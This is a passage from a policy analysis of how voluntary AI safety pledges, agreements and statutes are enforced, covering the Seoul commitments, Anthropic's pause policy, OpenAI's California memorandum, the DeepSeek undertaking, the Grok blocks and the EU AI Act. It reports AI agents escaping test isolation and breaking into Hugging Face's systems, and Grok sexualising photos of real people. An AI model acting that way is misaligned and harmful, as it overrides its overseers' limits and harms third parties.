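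Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and that some may be keeping their word privately. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Scoring companies only on what they publish also lets each of them control its score. Wang and colleagues also point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators. If Anthropic can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without harming its security, others probably can too.

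That reply justifies asking for more disclosure, but it doesn't make the scores a measure of compliance. The scores can also overstate compliance, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score therefore shows that a company has documents it can cite. The low scores are better evidence about the pledge than about the companies, because they show how little an outsider could establish seventeen months after the first seven companies signed.

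Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, fit the kind of company making them, and come with public reporting, such as a transparency report six months after signing. The Joint Commitment of 2026 fits the companies making it fairly well, since its controls are written for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Its deadlines partly meet the recommendation on evidence. Nothing in the reported text requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

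Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. People outside must be able to see what the company did, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and impose consequences. An audit under the Joint Commitment could meet all three conditions inside the company, with the board committee as the competent body, but it meets none of them for the public. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from medical-device rules to treaty inspections, and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design, though the ratings are one analyst's.

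### What happened after Seoul

The largest Western developers have complied well with the Seoul commitments, while some other signatories have done little. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories with published frontier safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months.

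Having a framework is a low bar. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The low scores show how much room the pledge's wording left, but they are not evidence that the companies broke it, since the companies had not agreed to meet this demanding standard.

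The clearest dispute over an alleged breach concerned Google. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety document known as a model card. A short one appeared about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the March release experimental and said it had tested the model properly. The Seoul text required transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could defend their reading, and no official body existed to settle the question.

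It is too early to say how well companies are keeping the 2026 pledges. The first deadline under the Joint Commitment has not yet passed, and the Dumfries House Principles are a day old.

### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

Companies can also change a pledge instead of breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known example of a company binding itself. Anthropic committed to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. The promise was unusual because it did not depend on what rivals did.

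In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the more demanding material to the industry-wide list. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as targets on which it would publicly grade itself rather than hard commitments.

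Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which could make the world more dangerous. Some of the safeguards it had planned for very capable models, particularly security against the best-resourced states, were probably beyond any single company. Testing had also proved less clear-cut than expected, so a model could be neither plainly safe nor plainly over a threshold. Finally, governments had not introduced the rules Anthropic had hoped would follow. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training would not have helped anyone.

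Critics replied that a commitment to pause is valuable because it applies when stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, found the change understandable but saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that prompts alarm.

Both sides have a point, but the critics' point matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on a pledge. Anthropic may well be right about what is best for the world, but it could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it was already clear that competitors might not stop. If a company will drop a promise once it decides that its rivals' behaviour justifies doing so, the promise is only a forecast of what the company will do. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change, which is better than leaving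 the old text online and ignoring it.

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on other developers before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes are hard to call a breach of the Seoul commitments, because each company writes the framework it promises to follow. By contrast, an Australian company that has given the ACCC an enforceable undertaking needs the regulator's consent to change it.

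Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal advocate among developers for slowing frontier AI development together. That fits the company's argument that pausing works only collectively. However, the reported text of the Joint Commitment, which Amodei signed, does not oblige anyone to slow down.

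### When a broken pledge becomes a legal matter

A company can break the law by making a false statement about a pledge, even though the pledge itself isn't legally binding. The obvious way to enforce this is through the FTC's power over deceptive practices. But the FTC would have difficulty showing that consumers cared, and a broken promise doesn't prove that the promise was false when the company made it. The FTC has the best case against a company that tells the public it follows a practice while doing something else. Anthropic is fairly safe because it announced its change.

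The first penalty is also usually small, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for an initial deceptive statement. It can instead turn the promise into an order. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, and in 2012 finalised a settlement that carried no fine but bound the company for twenty years. When the FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. In the earlier inequality, the sanction *S* is therefore close to zero for a first broken pledge but can be very large for a second.

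Regulators have already used deception law against companies that sell AI, mostly over claims about what their products could do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay the FTC $193,000 in a case announced in 2024. The same year, Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, over its claims of a very low error rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it had to disclose more about its products' accuracy. Its claim is closer to a safety pledge than DoNotPay's, because it had published a specific number that hospitals might rely on. The FTC has since become more cautious. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review cases that might burden AI innovation.

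Securities law protects investors, who may care about safety failures more than chatbot users do. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, shareholders who sue must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Vague statements rarely meet this test. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned over breaches of an ethics code that he had publicly promoted. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, because a code of ethics expresses aspirations rather than a claim that everyone follows it.

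Most of the language in the four pledges would fail in the same way. No one could win a case over "prudence at the frontier", for example. The Joint Commitment may be different once the deadlines pass. If a listed company tells investors in February that an independent auditor has assessed its controls when none has, it has made a false statement of fact. The pledge's practical legal effect would then come from the later statements it prompts companies to make.

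Going public increases this exposure. A company selling shares in an initial public offering is liable for material misstatements in its registration documents even if it made them innocently, and it can't use the protection that American law gives listed companies for many forward-looking statements. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports, citing Reuters. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company hid the risk, so securities law may encourage companies to disclose dangers without giving them much reason to reduce those dangers.

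No court or regulator seems to have penalised an AI developer for breaking any of the four pledges. Investors have sued over statements about AI, but one such case, brought against Apple in 2025, was about when new features for its assistant Siri would arrive. The class action against OpenAI over its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face relies on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers, and concerns what the models did rather than what the company had promised.

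The federal government does not seem eager to bring the first case. After signing the Joint Commitment, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC.

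## Agreements that a court or regulator can enforce

If a company faces legal trouble for breaking a public pledge, it is usually because of something it said about the pledge. Some agreements with AI developers let governments enforce commitments more directly, through a contract or an enforceable undertaking. OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, probably the most detailed agreement of this kind with a frontier developer, has features of both.

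### What a government needs in a contract

A government would most obviously offer money as consideration, but it could instead offer land for a data centre or access to public data, or give up a legal claim. Courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair. In English law even a token payment is enough, although American courts are more suspicious of payments made only as a formality.

A cross-border contract also needs to specify which law applies and who hears disputes. A host state could insist on its own courts, but if the company has no assets there, the state would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and that court might refuse. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign awards. But arbitration is a poor way to get an urgent order, so a judge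 near the company's headquarters is more useful than an arbitrator if the company is about to release a model twenty days early.

Termination clauses matter as much as remedies. Most American federal contracts let the government terminate "for convenience", without any breach by the company. The government then pays for work already done, usually with a reasonable profit, but not the profit the company expected on the rest. Developers' standard terms also often let them withdraw a service at short notice. A developer that can withdraw on thirty days' notice has in effect promised only thirty days of access, whatever the contract's stated length.

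A government generally can't give up its power to make law in an agreement. In 1867 Mississippi's legislature granted a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years in exchange for payments, and the state soon afterwards banned lotteries. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1880, reasoning that a legislature cannot bargain away its successors' power to protect the public. British courts apply a similar principle to ministers and officials. A company that makes a safety promise in exchange for a government's promise of no AI law for five years therefore can't stop the next parliament from passing one.

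A company may be able to claim compensation when the law changes, however. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Mining and oil companies often obtain "stabilisation clauses", some of which entitle them to compensation if a new law raises their costs. A small state that offered such a clause to attract a data centre might have to compensate the company for an AI law it passed later. Officials take less risk when they promise something within their own control, such as not objecting to a transaction, as California's attorney general promised OpenAI.

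### Italy's undertaking from DeepSeek

An authority can accept an undertaking without giving anything in exchange, but it needs a case that it could otherwise pursue. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek offered changes, including clearer and more prominent warnings in Italian. In a decision announced in January 2026, the authority made those commitments binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

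DeepSeek had 120 days to report on what it had done. If it breaks the commitments, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to €10 million. The authority got a quick result without having to prove anything, but it never ruled on whether the old warnings were unlawful, so other developers learned little about what the law requires of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar in that companies choose whether to sign it but the duties behind it come from the AI Act.

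A year earlier, DeepSeek had told a different Italian regulator, the data protection authority, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority responded by ordering the company to stop processing Italians' data. The most likely reason DeepSeek's attitude changed is that a warning label costs little, whereas complying with European data law could mean changing how it collects and stores data. The case is fair evidence that a distant company will accept a binding duty that costs little, but weak evidence that it would accept an expensive one, such as delaying a release.

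### OpenAI's bargain with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed moving its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects.

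The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and California's supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* attributes several changes to nearly a year of talks with them.

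California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a written agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, announced a "statement of no objection" on similar conditions the next day. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is almost certainly a contract despite its title. Its terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", the signatories state that they have authority to bind their parties, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. It also contains an exchange, because the attorney general "shall not object" to the restructuring if the information OpenAI provided was accurate and its circumstances did not materially change.

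The table lists the main promises. Its last column gives the ratings published that September by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups.

| OpenAI's promise | Limit in the text | Rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security | Covers the board and the nonprofit's safety committee, and does not mention staff | Potentially noncompliant |
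| The safety committee can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee consists of OpenAI's own directors | Compliant |
| 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of California | The attorney general gets notice but no veto | Presumed compliant |
| Nonprofit directors are available to meet officials twice a year, and senior executives every quarter | No list of what they must disclose | Presumed compliant |
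| Both headquarters stay in California | Subject to the directors' other duties | Compliant |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | None | To be determined |
| A public report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | No required contents | To be determined |

These terms are a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no say over safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also notes that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion in the final deal, compared with a reported $30 billion earlier that year.

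Some of the promises are weaker than the announcements suggested. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta announced a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". The clause lets OpenAI leave after giving notice if the board decides the mission requires a move. The clause on teenagers commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to them, which it could satisfy by doing very little.

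In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), critics of the deal said the for-profit company could still end up in charge, mainly because almost the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds majority. The safety committee's approval rights depend on a contract between the nonprofit and the company that the public has not seen, though California is entitled to a copy.

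Bonta and OpenAI set no penalty for a breach of their agreement. Either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge could probably order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, such as appointing a missing director. Damages would be small because little of the state's loss could be measured in money. Charity law gives the attorneys general a stronger tool by letting them act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* argues that this could cover directors who, for commercial reasons, fail to halt a dangerous release. Such a case would be hard to win, since the directors could usually point to some expert who had thought the release was safe.

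Before October 2025, either attorney general could have delayed a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted by suing, which is presumably why OpenAI conceded so much. They lost most of that leverage once the restructuring was complete. If Bonta learned now that OpenAI had given him inaccurate information, he could withdraw his non-objection, but a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after so many investors had bought into the company.

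### The first year of the agreement

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's performance on twenty promises. It rated five as kept, one as partly kept, three as potentially broken, one as uncertain and two as not yet due. It marked the other eight "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. Those eight include the meetings with the attorney general's office. The officials who attend presumably know whether the meetings are useful, so the state can monitor the agreement more easily than anyone else can. OpenAI must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the transactions that require notice, which eases the kind of staff shortage that testing bodies such as CAISI face.

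The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is court testimony from May 2026. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. It's hard to know how much the agreement contributed, because the committee already had these powers and the quoted testimony doesn't date the delays. OpenAI also kept its promise of a second nonprofit-only director by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, but it met the agreement's requirement about six weeks early.

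The hardest test came by accident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which the company was supposed to have isolated for testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these earlier problems.

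Not For Private Gain sees the incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI puts the mission first on safety. The concern is reasonable but would be hard to turn into a claim for breach. The clause governs what directors may consider, and engineers appear to have made the decisions in June and July. To show a breach, Bonta would need evidence that the board or the committee had weighed profits, for example in deciding how closely to supervise testing. The agreement gives him a right to ask for meetings but not to inspect the company's records of such incidents.

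Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under older law rather than the memorandum. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, which in California covers deceptive business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents to the public.

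An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' models have also reached outside systems during tests. This is some evidence that OpenAI's practices were not unusually careless, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company misdescribed them.

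The choice of claims makes sense because the memorandum has no fines, whereas the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant, on top of court orders and the return of money obtained unlawfully. Bonta is suing both the nonprofit and the company, so if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the maximum fine would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, and a million recipients would raise the maximum to $5 billion.

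The memorandum did not prevent the suit, because Bonta had reserved all his rights when he signed it. Jennings has also kept the option of taking legal action. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that her office had served the company with an investigative subpoena. Members of the public can only petition officials to act. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition that includes Economic Security California has asked Bonta to review whether OpenAI is keeping to the agreement.

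### What breaking an order cost Facebook

The best evidence on the penalty for breaking an enforceable promise to a regulator comes from Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC. The settlement carried no fine, but it barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to check it every two years.

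The assessor, PwC, found that the controls were working effectively, including in its report on 2015 to 2017. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through another company's app. The FTC then investigated and concluded that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends who had restricted what they shared. An outside assessor that relies on what the company tells it can miss a serious breach, and the same risk may apply to the auditors that AI developers are starting to hire under the Joint Commitment of September 2026.

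The $5 billion penalty in 2019 was by far the largest the FTC had ever imposed over privacy. It equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Facebook also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally and could face criminal penalties for a false certification.

Two of the five commissioners still voted against the deal. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that a company which breaks the law, pays a large penalty and keeps a profitable business model has not really lost. Facebook's share price rose on the day the press first reported the figure, apparently because investors had feared a larger one. The case shows that a breach can be very expensive, but that the penalty may come seven years after the promise. An AI developer deciding whether to cut a safety test short this month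 would give little weight to a penalty that far off.

Authorities can also obtain money in a first settlement, particularly when they act together. In August 2026, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay a group of states $12.1 billion and make child safety reforms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026). Delaware's share was up to $103 million. AI developers may soon face a similar federal process. On 14 October, the FTC served civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer protection, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If either company settles, the normal result would be an order like Facebook's.

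### Three countries block Grok

Blocking a service works much faster than a fine. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent two notices to X and to Grok's developer, xAI, in early January. It imposed the block after finding that the replies relied mostly on users reporting bad images after the fact. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

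The Philippines and Malaysia had restored access by 23 January, and Indonesia restored it on 1 February. The terms varied:

- Philippine officials said the company had committed to removing the image-manipulation feature from the version offered there.
- Malaysia's regulator said X had put extra safeguards in place. It promised to keep monitoring and to act on further breaches.
- Indonesia's communications ministry said X had sent a letter setting out concrete steps. It made the return conditional, said it would keep testing the measures, and reserved the right to block Grok again.

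The governments described these promises in press statements but do not seem to have published the letters or the results of any later tests, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the company promised or how officials checked that it complied. The promises work much like undertakings, because each government could use its existing power to block the service if the company broke them. However, they lack the public register and court orders that come with an Australian undertaking.

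At the end of January, Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it complied with 29 of 43 requests. Because the test took place outside Southeast Asia, it doesn't prove that the company broke any promise it made there, but it shows that the product often did not behave as the company's general announcement had said. The effect of the three blocks is also hard to judge, because British, Californian and European authorities were pressing the company over the same images.

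Still, officials could impose the blocks within days and lift them as soon as they got what they wanted, which was not possible with the Facebook order. Blocks suit a problem that anyone can see by typing a request into a chatbot. They would do much less about a danger that exists only inside a developer's laboratory, and they depend on the market being worth enough for the company to want to return.

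### When the company sets the limits

Governments also buy from AI developers, and may then be subject to the developer's conditions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms excluded the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to accept other military work but refused to drop the two exclusions.

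Pentagon officials said they did not intend to do either thing and that existing law and policy dealt with both. They objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations, perhaps while one was under way. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy commercial data on people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine it into detailed profiles of a whole population. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the two exclusions had not interfered with any mission.

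If the law already forbade both uses, the exclusions would have barely restricted the Pentagon, so the dispute matters only for uses that are lawful but that Anthropic thinks are dangerous. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments should decide those cases. But a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can normally go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had three other suppliers under contract.

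Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February and threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which the department made formal in early March. The department had previously used such powers with foreign adversaries in mind.

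Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures before her. She found that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but that the government had probably gone further and punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. As a result, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts that spring but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

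Contract law played only a small part in this dispute. Nobody forced Anthropic to remove its exclusions, but it lost the customer and had to go to court to limit the damage. A government that signs a contract keeps its regulatory powers, so a company that relies on the contract has to consider how the government might use those powers against it.

Limits on use are also hard to enforce in court, because a company may never learn what a classified user did with its model. Controlling the servers is more practical. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the night of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved. After criticism, it added explicit wording on domestic surveillance within days. California and Delaware had fought to preserve OpenAI's safety committee,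 and Not For Private Gain has since asked OpenAI to disclose whether that committee reviewed the contract.

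## Statutes that apply to AI developers

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's clause because no company has to sell to the Pentagon, though refusing had consequences. It cannot opt out of a statute that covers it. Four laws now impose duties specifically on developers of advanced models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. None of them requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The maximum fine for a single breach ranges from about $21,000 under the Korean law to more than $1 billion for a large developer under the EU's.

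| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of frontier models, with the same revenue threshold as California | AI businesses, with safety duties for "high-performance" systems |
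| Link to the territory | Offering the model on the EU market | None spelled out, though several leading developers have headquarters there | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | Having systems that may affect users in Korea |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the most advanced, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, report serious incidents | Similar to California, plus filings with a state office | Tell users about the use of AI, appoint a local representative, manage the risks of high-performance systems |
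| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Who enforces | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| When enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In force since January 2026, but with a grace period of at least a year for most fines |

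### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The European Commission interprets placing a model on the market as first making it available there, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. Developers can avoid the rules by keeping a model out of the EU, as some have done with particular products. The rules usually do not cover unreleased models either, unless the developer uses them to provide a service to others.

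A developer's obligations depend mainly on how much computing power it used in training. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 of the EU AI Act currently requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

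The law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The developer must then test the model by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in California, so a model between the two thresholds is subject to the heavier duties in Europe and to none under SB 53.

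A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, but its duties continue until the Commission agrees. Because a developer usually knows how much computing power it plans to use, the AI Office should often learn about a model before the public does. An authority that relies on a memorandum may have to learn about a model from a phone call or the press.

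Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the AI Office can escalate from requesting documents to evaluating the model itself to requiring the developer to act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that last step can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A company that refuses evaluators access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules. In the United States, CAISI cannot penalize a company that stops sharing its models.

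The AI Act also includes a form of enforceable undertaking. If the Commission is concerned about a systemic risk, the developer can offer measures to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Italy's competition authority used a similar process with DeepSeek over warning labels, but measures under the AI Act could address a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

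### The Code of Practice, a negotiated text inside a statute

In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This requirement doesn't specify how much testing is enough or who judges the result. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail.

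The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code. The European Commission says that more than 1,400 people took part, from companies, universities, campaign groups, copyright holders and national governments. They sent over 1,600 written submissions across three rounds of consultation. The experts published the text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act and just over three weeks before the duties began.

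The Code can fairly be called negotiated, although companies did not write it or have a veto over it. It would have been of little use if the main developers had refused to sign, so the experts had reason to listen to them. The companies also had reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had failed.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories did, and to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release. Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro led to an argument about what "transparency" meant. Under the Code, it is much easier to establish that a report is missing, and a regulator expects to receive it.

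A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives it an easier way to show that it meets them, and the European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not implemented everything at once. When it sets a fine, it must take commitments under the Code into account, which presumably means a smaller fine for a company that made a serious effort. Signing does not bring immunity, and only compliance with formal European standards creates a legal presumption that a company is obeying these rules.

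Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can withdraw at any time. Unlike a public pledge, the Code is backed by a statute, the AI Act, which a company must still obey if it withdraws. The company must then explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its measures with those in the Code. In practice, the Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

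Meta refused to sign any of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It thought the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement carried by The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now names 21 full signatories, down from about 26 at the start. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company was on the list, and there is still none.

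Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign the code. The accusation has some merit, because companies that refuse face extra questions. But a regulator has to ask more questions when it knows less about a company, and Meta has refused and kept operating in Europe. xAI's partial signature suggests that companies object more to the copyright rules than to the safety rules, at least when choosing which to accept in public.

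### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and makes them liable if they don't follow them. Morrison Foerster (2025) lists this failure as a ground for a penalty, alongside missing documents, unlawful statements and unreported incidents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The companies that joined the Seoul commitments had already promised to write such frameworks, so California's main contribution was to allow lawsuits against companies that ignore theirs.

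SB 53 also makes false statements about safety easier to pursue than consumer protection law does, because the attorney general probably does not need to show that the statements affected what consumers bought. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

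SB 53 stops a company from quietly ignoring its framework, but the company can still weaken it, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days with a short reason. A change like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would easily meet that requirement.

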